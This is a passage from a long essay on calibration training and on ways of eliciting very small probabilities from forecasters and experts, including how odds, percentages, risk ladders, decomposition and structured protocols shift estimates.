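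A single session seems to provide most of the benefit, which is partly good news for an organisation that wants to train its staff. But people may have improved so quickly because they simply learned to write lower numbers, which would leave them little to learn after the first session. If they were getting better at telling strong grounds for an answer from weak ones, they would probably have gone on improving with practice. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, raised the same doubt about the few methods known to reduce overconfidence. They thought these methods may have suggested to people how to change their answers without giving them a better sense of how much they knew.

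One of the studies Perceptronics summarises helps separate the two possibilities. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 general-knowledge questions to twelve untrained people, fifteen who had trained extensively a year earlier, and eight academics who studied confidence judgments. The previously trained group did somewhat better than the untrained one, so part of the skill had lasted. The academics were slightly underconfident on average, but their calibration curves were as flat as the untrained group's. They had lowered all their numbers without getting better at judging which answers were more likely to be right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff called this a technical correction and thought it was all a person could get from reading the research.

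Later studies, including *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000), have confirmed that feedback can reduce overconfidence. There is also some evidence that practice on general questions can help with real forecasts. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023), 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about American college football over eleven weeks. Less than half an hour of the app's more challenging general training modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their Brier scores. This result comes from matching similar students, which is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. Kelly and Mandel also list studies in which feedback failed, including one on predicting the results of cancer trials.

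### Weather forecasters and daily feedback

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who learned calibration on the job. They forecast the same kind of event day after day and see the outcome within hours. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded in a review that forecasters with several years' practice giving probabilities were quite well calibrated. Moore and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler in which meteorologists' next-day rain forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.13. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters scored 0.14 in the last week of each question.

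The two scores are hard to compare, because a Brier score depends on how predictable the events are as well as on calibration. A forecaster who says 20% every day in a place where it rains one day in five gets 0.16 without using any information about that day's weather. The calibration of experienced meteorologists is better evidence than their score, but it does not show that feedback alone made them well calibrated. Meteorologists also have physical models and long records of what followed similar conditions, which political analysts usually lack.

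The US Weather Bureau forecasters in Brier's 1950 table presumably also saw the next day's weather, yet their probabilities of rain were still too high. The table is too small to prove much, but it suggests that seeing outcomes may not be enough unless someone also compares them with the stated probabilities.

Even daily feedback provides little evidence about small probabilities. A meteorologist who forecasts a 1% chance of rain on thirty days a year will make 300 such forecasts in ten years. If the forecasts are accurate, it should rain on about three of those days. If the true chance is 3%, it should rain on about nine, so a career is long enough to reveal the error. If she forecasts 0.1% equally often, she will probably see no rain on those days in ten years, and she could easily miss a tenfold error in either direction.

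### An hour of training in the tournament

The Good Judgment Project ran the largest experiment on training outside the laboratory. It randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or no training, and kept those who returned the next year in the same group. Forecasters completed the training online in no more than an hour, before making any forecasts.

The training material changed from year to year, but its core was a set of rules for thinking about probability. Trainees learned to look for comparison classes (sets of similar past cases) and to start from how often the event had happened in them. They also learned to average different opinions, use statistical models where suitable ones existed, and watch for common biases. Moore and colleagues add that the trainers warned against excessive caution as well as overconfidence. Trainees also took a short knowledge test, on which they stated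 their confidence and then saw how accurate they had been.

Trained forecasters did better in all four years. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues reported the first two years' results in 2014, and the project later published the results for all four. The scores here use Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.

| Tournament | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
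| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

An improvement of 6% to 12% over most of a year is a large gain for one hour of training, but it is less clear which part of the training produced it. In the first year, the project gave a third group a course on building scenarios. Those forecasters learned to question their assumptions and work through best and worst cases, much as intelligence analysts already do. They improved by 11%, about the same as the group that studied probability. Since two different courses worked about equally well, some of the benefit may come from anything that makes people take more care. Trained forecasters also made more forecasts per question, which in some years accounted for part of their advantage. Revising a forecast as news comes in is useful, but it is a different skill from estimating a risk accurately.

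In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which of the rules they had used. Forecasts made with comparison classes were more accurate than the rest, but those made with the course's political advice, such as studying the main players and their preferences, were not. The forecasters reported their own use of the rules, and people may use comparison classes mostly on questions that have good ones, and those questions are probably easier. Still, the result agrees with the older advice to start with a base rate.

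Moore and colleagues found that tournament training cut average overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points among people who worked alone, and from 2.8 to 0.7 points among those who worked in teams. In both settings, about two-thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from picking the right outcome more often. For those working alone, average confidence fell from 64.9% to 63.5%, and the share of correct picks rose from 60.7% to 61.5%.

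The benefit of training did not fade over the forecasting year. Moore and colleagues suggest that regular scoring may have helped to preserve it, but every forecaster received scores, so the experiment could not test this. Forecasters with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one, even though they had received feedback on dozens of questions a year. This counts against the view that overconfidence is simply due to a lack of feedback. It fits better with Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's finding that people learn most of what they can from feedback almost at once.

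Training did not prevent accuracy from falling as confidence approached 100%. The drop occurred in all four groups, including the people who had both training and a team. The average gain of about two points came from forecasts across the whole range, most of which were far from certain.

### Two minutes of advice

Friedman could survey each official only once, so he could not give people their own results and test them again. Instead, he gave a random group of officials a short briefing before they began. He showed them earlier participants' calibration curve and explained that those participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment. Officials spent an average of two minutes on the briefing.

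The 689 officials who read the briefing had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not. This seems to contradict the older finding that warnings do not work. The difference may be that Friedman showed officials how people in their own profession had erred and told them which way to adjust their numbers, whereas people can think a general warning applies to somebody else.

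Friedman attributes 91% of the gain to greater caution, with a margin of error from 65% to well over 100%. The average distance between an official's answers and 50% fell from 28 percentage points to 23, so the typical answer moved from about 78% to 73%, or from 22% to 27%.

On this survey, almost any push towards 50% would have helped, and even the briefed group did worse than someone answering 50% to every question would have. The experiment shows that officials will take simple advice and that the advice suited these questions, but not that they became better at telling a strong judgment from a weak one or would still be more careful a month later. Friedman says that researchers need to find out which methods build lasting skill and which only make people cautious for a while.

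### Analysts who were already too cautious

Kelly and Mandel used the Hubbard course to separate caution from skill. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts about a week before the course and usually within a few days after it. Each test had twenty true-or-false questions and twenty range questions about the populations of large cities, and the two tests were matched for difficulty or familiarity.

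The analysts were overconfident when they gave ranges and underconfident when they answered true-or-false questions. Averaged over both tests, their 90% ranges contained the true population only about 56% of the time. On the true-or-false questions, they were right about 12 percentage points more often than they expected.

Training that improved people's judgment of their own knowledge should have corrected both errors. After the course, the analysts gave wider ranges, which contained the answer much more often, but they became more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Analysts who improved most on one task were no more likely than others to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course had lowered the analysts' confidence generally. They point out that the course would have looked highly effective if the analysts had been tested only on range questions, and harmful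 if they had been tested only on true-or-false questions.

The study had no control group, so practice on the first test could explain some of the change. But practice seems unlikely to make people more accurate about their ranges and less accurate about their other answers. A push towards caution explains both results, and it is roughly what the course provided. Its examples dealt mostly with overconfidence, and trainees heard several times that they were probably overconfident.

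Mandel and Barnes had found that the Canadian analysts' real forecasts were underconfident, so if the analysts' colleagues applied the course's lesson in their daily work, their forecasts could become less useful. An employer should find out whether its staff are overconfident or underconfident before it buys a course to correct them, and the answer may differ between tasks, even for the same person.

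### What caution does to a small probability

When officials think an outcome is unlikely, Friedman advises them to treat its chance as closer to 40% than to 10%. The advice is reasonable for his survey, in which statements that officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. An engineer who applied it to the risk of a reactor accident would vastly overestimate that risk.

The trouble is that "be less certain" can mean different things near the ends of the scale. Suppose that a course teaches a forecaster to move every probability a fifth of the way towards 50%, close to the average change that Friedman's briefing produced. If she would have said *q*, she now says

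0.5 + 0.8(*q* − 0.5) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*.

Under this rule she can never give a probability below 10%. An estimate of 0.1% becomes 10.1%, about a hundred times larger. Alternatively, she could shrink her log-odds by a fifth, which means raising the odds to the power 0.8. An estimate of 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) then becomes 0.4% (odds of about 1 to 251). The table compares the two rules.

| Original forecast | Moved a fifth of the way to 50% | Log-odds reduced by a fifth |
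|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 33.7% |
| 10% | 18% | 14.7% |
| 5% | 14% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 10.0% | 0.06% |

For a forecast of 30%, the two rules differ by less than half a percentage point, so feedback on questions with mid-range probabilities could not show which rule a trainee had learned. For a forecast of 0.1%, their answers differ by a factor of 25. The first rule also loses most of the information in her small forecasts, since it turns risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 alike into roughly 10%.

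A gentle correction is sometimes too small. In the 1977 experiments, people who gave odds of 1,000 to 1 were wrong 19% of the time, so even raising their stated chance of error from 0.1% to 10% would not have been enough. But they were choosing between two answers to a quiz question, where someone who knows nothing is right half the time. For a reactor accident or a coup, someone with no particular knowledge of the case should fall back on the base rate. If such events happen in 1% of years and a forecaster says 0.1%, moving her log-odds a fifth of the way towards the base rate gives about 0.16%. For small risks, the tournament's lesson about comparison classes is therefore more promising than any general advice to be humble, provided that a sensible comparison class exists.

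Whether training works for small risks is unknown. None of these training studies reports a separate score for forecasts below 5%. Friedman gives one average per group, covering all its answers. Kelly and Mandel used a true-or-false scale that ran from 50% to 100%, and they compared average confidence with average accuracy. IARPA tried to keep questions that looked nearly settled out of the tournament. The closest evidence is discouraging, since Moore and colleagues found a fall in accuracy near 100% in both trained and untrained groups.

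Training probably makes people less likely to round small risks down to zero. A forecaster who has seen that her "certain" answers are sometimes wrong has a good reason to stop writing 0% and 100%. Perceptronics found that people who never claimed complete certainty were sometimes less overconfident than others and never more so. But seeing these errors doesn't help the forecaster choose between 1% and 0.1%, and if she responds by moving all her forecasts towards 50%, she will inflate both.

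A short course also can't easily provide the missing feedback. A trainee in the Hubbard tests answers only 100 true-or-false questions, and will probably be 99% sure of too few of them to learn how often such answers are wrong. The imaginary wheel doesn't help much either, because a 1% slice is 3.6 degrees wide and a 0.1% slice about a third of a degree, and few people would firmly prefer a bet on one to a bet on the other.

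There is also an objection in principle to training people for calibration. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) suggest that such training may be misplaced. They show that a person who judges a set of similar events without learning any outcomes along the way should expect to be well calibrated only if she regards the events as independent.

Small risks often don't meet that condition, because one hidden cause can produce many failures at once. Imagine an engineer who assesses a hundred pumps of the same design. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a design flaw will make half of them fail within a year, and that otherwise none will fail. She should give each pump a 5% chance of failing, but she expects about fifty failures or none, rather than five. Nine times in ten, a trainer who checked her forecasts at the end of the year would find a hundred forecasts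 of 5% and no failures, and would tell her to give lower numbers next time.

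## The case for changing how the question is asked

Calibration training assumes that a forecaster has a probability in mind and needs help to state it accurately, but she may have no such number for a very small risk. She may believe only that a dam failure this year is possible but very unlikely, and 1%, 0.1% and 1 in a million all fit that belief. When asked for a figure, she has to work one out on the spot, and she will draw on the question's units, its examples or the choices on the form. If people arrive at very small probabilities in this way, any wording will influence the answer, and the remedy is to design better questions.

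### The same risk in percentages and in odds

The most dramatic evidence comes from a survey about human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how superforecasters and experts spent several months estimating the chances of global catastrophes. The institute also asked 912 college graduates some of the questions. These graduates were mostly from the UK and the US, according to Williams, a co-author of one of the institute's reports. The graduates' median estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

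The institute then went back to people from the same sample with a different question. It first showed them ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the chance of each catastrophe by filling in X in "1-in-X".

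| Event, by 2100 | Median, in percent | Median, as "1 in X" after the examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, but the ratio between them hardly changed: the AI figure was 40% of the total in the first survey and 50% in the second. The graduates seem to have had a fairly steady view of AI's share of the danger, but almost no view of how large the danger is. Psychologists saw a milder version of this in the 1970s, when they asked people how many Americans die each year from various causes. People told that 50,000 died in car accidents gave estimates two to five times as high as people told that 1,000 died by electrocution, but the two groups ranked the causes in much the same order.

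The answers given as odds don't necessarily reflect what the graduates really thought. A 1 in 15 million chance over the 78 years to 2100 implies about one extinction in 1.2 billion years, whereas mammal species typically last around a million years. Few of the graduates can have meant that. The survey shows that at least one of the two sets of answers is badly wrong, and possibly both.

The institute had also changed both the units and the examples at once, and readers of its announcement disagreed about which mattered. One thought odds alone would be enough, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another suspected the examples mattered and proposed an experiment. Some people would see tiny risks written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others would see everyday risks written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a particular number on a die.

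A follow-up by the institute suggests that the examples matter a good deal. Ezra Karger, its research director, described it in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a 2024 podcast interview. When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people picked the lowest one remaining. Karger thought these people might be very poor judges of small risks, or might just have wanted to convey that the risk is very low, in which case the number is no more exact than the word "remote".

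Asking for a percentage can also produce a number that seems too high for the view the person has described. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, but suggested about 15% when pressed for a number.

### Whether experts would move as much

An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than it affected the public, because most of the experts had already thought about these risks and formed settled views, and superforecasters are used to moving between odds and percentages. The reader who had raised the issue accepted this but pointed out that both groups' estimates could move less than the public's and still change drastically, for example if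 a change of format lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. When Karger was interviewed, his team had not yet tried the odds question on either group.

Experiments on other subjects give some support to both sides. In *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, Clausen and Welsh found that people with more expertise were less susceptible (a correlation of −0.46) to anchoring, the pull that a number someone has just seen exerts on their next estimate. But *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, a chapter on expert advice, points out that psychologists first documented the well-known error of reading too much into small samples among mathematical psychologists. Paul Slovic and John Monahan came closest to the question at issue in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (1995). They asked people to read descriptions of psychiatric patients and estimate how likely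 each patient was to harm someone. The estimates depended strongly on the response scale and were lower when the scale offered more small probabilities. Slovic and Monahan then repeated the study with experienced forensic clinicians and got the same result.

Those clinicians judged the risk of violence for a living, so professional experience alone does not seem to protect people from the effect of the question's format. Someone who has already worked out a number would probably give more consistent answers across formats. But consistency is little evidence of accuracy, since an expert who has been saying "10%" at conferences for five years will say it in any format, whether or not it is right.

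### Comparison with known risks

People are often better at saying which of two things is larger than at measuring either. A questioner can therefore ask whether a risk is higher or lower than one with a known probability, then move up or down a list of such risks until the answer changes.

Karger demonstrated the method on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. He asked her for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that deadly allergies to stings were probably more common than fatal lightning strikes, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was at least twenty times too low and her second was off by less than a factor of two.

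The comparison gave her a number to start from and something to reason about. She knew a little about allergies and lightning, but could use that knowledge only when she had to compare the two. This is a single case, though, and Karger himself said that nobody knew whether such comparisons help on average.

A risk ladder is a list of known risks in order of size. Organisations have long used ladders to explain risks to the public, but according to *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, researchers had not systematically studied them as a way of eliciting estimates. The paper's three studies were designed to do that. The graduates who picked the lowest example on the list show what can go wrong. A ladder needs rungs well below and well above any plausible answer, and even then the person who builds it decides where the middle is.

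Varying the comparisons can weaken the influence of any single rung. Clausen and Welsh tested a tool called MOLE (for "more or less"), which repeatedly asks people which of two values is closer to the truth and builds an estimate from their choices. When 62 participants gave estimates directly, their answers correlated at 0.27 with an anchor they had been shown. With MOLE, the correlation was 0.02. That result concerns anchoring in general, and a method can reduce anchoring without making estimates accurate.

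Some forecasters change the unit instead. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, eight forecasters from the group Samotsvety estimated the risk that someone in London would die in a nuclear explosion in the following month. They used micromorts, each of which is a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Their combined estimate was 24, with a range from 7 to 61 after they set aside the most extreme forecasts. In percentages, that is 0.0024%, with a range from 0.0007% to 0.0061%, and it is harder to see that the top of the range is nearly nine times the bottom.

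### Choosing the order of magnitude first

Forecasters who know nothing about lightning can still estimate a rough range before giving an exact figure. Stan Pinsent, commenting on a post by the institute, proposed that people first say whether a risk lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then narrow it down. The analyst from the opening example might first put the risk of a president's fall from office between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, then settle on 1 in 33.

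A list of probability bands gives every tenfold step the same space on the page. A form that accepts only whole percentages offers 99 answers from 1% to 99% but none between 0 and 1%, so anyone with a risk of 0.2% in mind must either enter zero or overstate it fivefold. But the range of the bands can also affect the answer. A respondent who has no idea and picks the middle will answer 1 in 10,000 if the bands run from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, but 1 in 100,000 if they run to 1 in a billion. Pinsent suggested this format but did not test it.

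*Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy* reports three experiments on a related change of wording. College students answered 40 general-knowledge questions. Some gave the probability that each answer was right, while others said how many they would get right out of 100 questions on which they felt equally sure. The second group gave lower figures and claimed complete certainty less often. Picturing a hundred similar cases may remind people that some of them will go wrong. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the question would need a much larger number, and probably no one can picture 10,000 cases.

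### Asking about the event and its opposite

An expert's estimates of the chance that a dam fails this year and the chance that it holds must add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one estimate is wrong, and the questioner can find this out without waiting a year.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports Friedman's use of this check to show that security officials lean towards judging statements true. In one pair of questions, a random half of the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Over 280 such pairs, the two average answers added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of the pairs. Friedman suggests that it may be easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, and that people tend to agree with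 whatever statement they are shown.

He advises never asking about one outcome alone. In 2002, American analysts considered whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. There were reasons to think so, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. If the analysts had been asked what the tubes were for, and told to divide 100% among centrifuges, rockets and other uses, they would have had to take some probability away from rockets to give it to centrifuges.

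Checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% makes it easier to find errors in small probabilities than to correct them. An engineer might give a dam a 3% chance of failing and, a week later, a 99% chance of holding. The total is only two percentage points too high, but her second answer implies a 1% chance of failure, a third of her first estimate. Scaling both answers to total 100% puts the chance of failure at 2.9%, while averaging her two estimates of failure puts it at 2%.

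Pinsent suggested a similar but broader check. If someone puts extinction from all biological causes at 1% and extinction from natural pandemics at 0.8%, the questioner can point out that natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk, and ask if that is what they meant. Statisticians can also repair inconsistent answers afterwards. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018) describes a procedure that adjusts a person's probabilities until they obey the rules of probability, which can make them more accurate. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues also give more weight to people whose answers were consistent to begin with. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because 0.01% and 99.99% add up to 100% whatever the true risk is.

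### Reasons against, and imagined failure

Forecasters who are sure of an outcome have usually thought more about why it will happen than about why it might not. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested a simple remedy in 1980. People who had to list reasons for and against each possible answer to a quiz question were better calibrated than people who just answered. In a second experiment, participants wrote one reason for their chosen answer, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against the answer modestly improved calibration. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, presumably because people had already thought of supporting reasons themselves.

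Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions in the field, developed a group version called the "premortem". The project leader tells the team to assume that a year has passed and the project has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why, and the team then collects the reasons. The method builds on an experiment in *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), which found that people explain an event more fully when they treat it as certain, and that it made little difference whether they placed it in the past or the future. A premortem also lets a junior engineer mention a flaw that she might otherwise keep to herself.

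Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Nobody in that experiment could check the plan's true chance of success, so it is unclear whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

Both exercises can bring back a risk that forecasters had dropped, but they can also make a small risk seem larger than it is. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched a sample from the crime. They took the possibility of a chance match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. A team that spends an afternoon imagining how its dam could collapse will find a collapse very easy to imagine, but they won't learn from the exercise whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%.

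Hertwig and his colleagues found that people neglect rare events when making choices. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* reports that people can do this while also overestimating how likely the same events are. In a field study in that paper, people behaved more cautiously straight after a suicide bombing, even though they believed that the risk had gone down. So an engineer might overestimate a risk in a workshop and then neglect it at work. It seems wise to use the exercises to identify possible failures, and to estimate how likely those are in a separate step, using the base rate.

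### Ranges and the IDEA protocol

Most people give 90% ranges that are too narrow, as the Canadian analysts did. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, changed the order of the task. They asked each expert four questions:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
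4. How confident are you that the range you gave contains the true value?

In the usual method, the questioner sets a confidence level and the expert gives a range to match. In this one, the expert picks a range and then says how confident she is that it contains the true value, which people seem to find easier. Asking for the two limits before the best guess also keeps her from settling on one number and adding a little on each side.

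Epidemiologists and public health experts used the four-question method to predict rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists used it to predict populations of marine invertebrates. After the researchers converted all the experts' ranges to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, a higher rate than in most earlier studies. In direct comparisons, the four-question method did better than the usual method by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, but the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice that.

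Converting ranges to a common confidence level needs care when the quantity is a small rate. Suppose a doctor thinks between 0.1% and 2% of patients will react badly to a drug, with a best guess of 0.5%, and is 50% sure of the range. To reach 90% confidence, the standard conversion multiplies the distance from 0.5% to each end of the range by 1.8. The new range runs from −0.22% to 3.2%, but a negative share of patients is impossible. Applying the same factor on a logarithmic scale gives a range from 0.03% to 6.1%, so the analyst's choice of scale affects the tail risks attributed to the expert.

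The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) uses such questions in a group procedure, which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) describe in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. Each expert first studies the evidence and answers in private. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ, what evidence they used and whether they understood the question the same way. They do not have to agree. Each expert then answers again in private, and the facilitator combines the second answers, commonly by averaging them. For the probability of a single event, the experts answer only the first three questions, because no one could later check a range around a probability against a true value.

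The protocol's main users have been ecologists and biosecurity agencies, though some builders of AI risk models have also adopted it. For small risks, its most useful step may be the discussion, because people who seem to disagree by a factor of a hundred have sometimes been answering different questions. But cutting the four questions to three removes the step that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested. Their evidence is about estimates of the number of sick people or sea creatures, so it does not automatically apply to the chance of a disaster.

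### Splitting an event into parts

Decomposition replaces one hard question with several easier ones. An engineer who cannot say how likely a dam is to fail may know roughly how often floods of a given size occur and how often a gate jams.

Splitting an event into its possible causes also protects against forgetting some of them. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine trouble, mischief and "all other problems". People estimated how often each was to blame. The group that saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. A second group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief. They should have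 attributed about 47% of failures to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%.

Experienced mechanics did the same. They put 6% of failures in the last branch of the full diagram and 21.5% in the last branch of the short one, when the correct figure for the short one was about 44%. The causes missing from the short diagram were ordinary faults that a mechanic deals with every week. If professionals overlook the ignition because a diagram leaves it out, they are unlikely to assign enough probability to a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

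Tversky and Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. Write *s*(A) for the support a person finds for description A. The judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is then

*P*(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If A consists of two separate parts, A₁ and A₂, the theory holds that *s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂). For example, if floods and earthquakes are the only possible natural disasters, "a natural disaster" and "a flood or an earthquake" are equally probable. According to the theory, a person finds at least as much support for the second description as for the first.

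Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. One group gave natural causes a 58% chance, while another group's estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32%, while the estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. The actual figures were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural, so splitting the categories made the students' estimates more accurate for natural causes but much less accurate for unnatural ones.

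Support theory predicts that the probabilities people give a statement and its exact opposite will add up to 100%, so the 110% in Friedman's surveys must have some other cause, such as a readiness to agree. Listing the parts can even lower an estimate. Karmarkar (2022) reports thirteen experiments in which people who learned the small probabilities of the separate pathways to an outcome thought the outcome less likely, even though they had also been told the total. Much of this effect came from a small group who gave extremely low answers and had not understood what the total was. These results are compatible with Tversky and Koehler's, because their students estimated the parts and the researchers added them up, whereas Karmarkar's participants looked at small numbers and then judged the whole intuitively. Anyone who breaks a risk into parts should therefore calculate the total rather than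 judge it intuitively.

Even correct arithmetic can produce a misleading estimate, and whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on how the parts combine. If a disaster requires five steps in sequence, the forecaster multiplies their probabilities. If any of several independent pathways is enough, she multiplies the chances that each will *not* occur and subtracts the result from 1.

| How the parts combine | Chance given to each part | Chance of the disaster |
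|---|---|---|
| Five steps, all necessary | 10% | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |
| Five steps, all necessary | 30% | 0.243% (about 1 in 410) |
| Eight pathways, any one sufficient | 1% | 7.7% |
| Eight pathways, any one sufficient | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Eight pathways, any one sufficient | 0.01% | 0.08% |

If a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of five steps and writes 10% for each where 30% is right, the final answer is 243 times too low (3⁵ = 243), although no single estimate looks unreasonable. If the errors are independent and some are too high while others are too low, they partly cancel, and a typical threefold error per step grows to about twelvefold in the product. But people's errors on related questions are usually in the same direction.

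A forecaster can also go wrong by treating the steps as unrelated. For the second step, she needs the probability that it happens *given that the first has happened*. Suppose that each of five safeguards fails 10% of the time on its own, but that whatever disables the first leaves each of the others with a 50% chance of failing. The chance that all five fail is then 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6%, which is 625 times the 0.001% she would get by treating the failures as independent.

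In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and suggested that a 50% chance at each would leave him with about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. One result cannot prove a 2% forecast wrong, but the stages were plainly connected, because a candidate who survived the first three had shown strength that would help him in the rest. With an 80% chance at each stage, his overall chance would have been about 26%.

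Asking about each pathway separately, by contrast, raises the estimate. Few people like to write "0.01%" beside a danger that a colleague has taken the trouble to describe, so they put down a token 1%. The total then depends on how many pathways the form lists. If the pathways are independent, eight at 1% each give a total of 7.7%, and sixteen give about 15%.

Estimating a risk as a chain of steps tends to make it look negligible, and estimating it as a list of pathways tends to inflate it, so an analyst with a strong opinion can choose the structure that supports her view. The obvious safeguard is to also estimate the risk as a whole, from a base rate if there is one, and to treat a large gap between the two estimates as a sign that something needs fixing. Decomposition is useful when data exist for at least some of the parts, as they do for floods and jammed gates, but without any data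 it only replaces one guess with several.

### A programme on very small probabilities

Most of these methods were developed on quiz questions, causes of death and animal populations, and researchers have rarely tested them on probabilities below 1%. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute set out to do so. Asking people about a risk they had left out can lead them to overestimate it. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes this as a kind of Heisenberg effect, after the physicist's principle that measuring a thing can disturb it.

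The institute planned to test top forecasters in two ways, with rewards for good answers. It would check whether their judgments of very small probabilities are consistent with one another, and whether those judgments are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers set the true probabilities. It was also trying out new questions, some of which used comparisons with the risk from lightning.

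The outcome matters for policy, Morris explains, because some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters cannot tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%, governments should treat every forecast of 0.000001% as 0.001%. Pinsent doubted this. He thought people are far more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse, because they so rarely think about anything that unlikely. The graduates who jumped from 2% to 1 in 30 million make it hard to be confident about the direction of such errors, but an experiment with known answers could measure it.

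In his 2024 interview, Karger said that some ways of asking for low probabilities were producing more accurate answers than others in an experiment led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov. Only a few hundred people had taken part, and he did not know whether the result would hold. It was also unclear whether people do better by thinking hard about a tiny risk or by giving the first number that occurs to them.

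Such experiments need questions with known answers, and the most important risks don't have them. Last year's lightning deaths are a good guide to this year's, but there is no such record for extinction caused by AI. Karger proposes working up to the hard questions gradually. A researcher could first ask for the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now. The base rate still helps with that question, although new technology may have changed it by then. The researcher could then ask about events for which the past is less and less of a guide.

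## The case for testing experts and weighting their answers

Questions with known answers can test people as well as methods. Organisers can use an engineer's answers to ten such questions to decide how far to trust her estimate of the risk that a dam will fail, without waiting to see whether it does.

Such tests are worth the trouble because experts differ so much. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate, meaning that their ranges contained the truth about as often as they should have. It is hard to pick out the good ones without a test. Good Judgment Project forecasters who rated themselves experts were about as well calibrated as the rest. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, found no reliable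 link between how narrow people's ranges were and how accurate their forecasts were. A plain average gives most of the weight to the badly calibrated majority. If calibration can be measured, it seems better to measure it and give more weight to the experts who do well.

### Cooke's classical model

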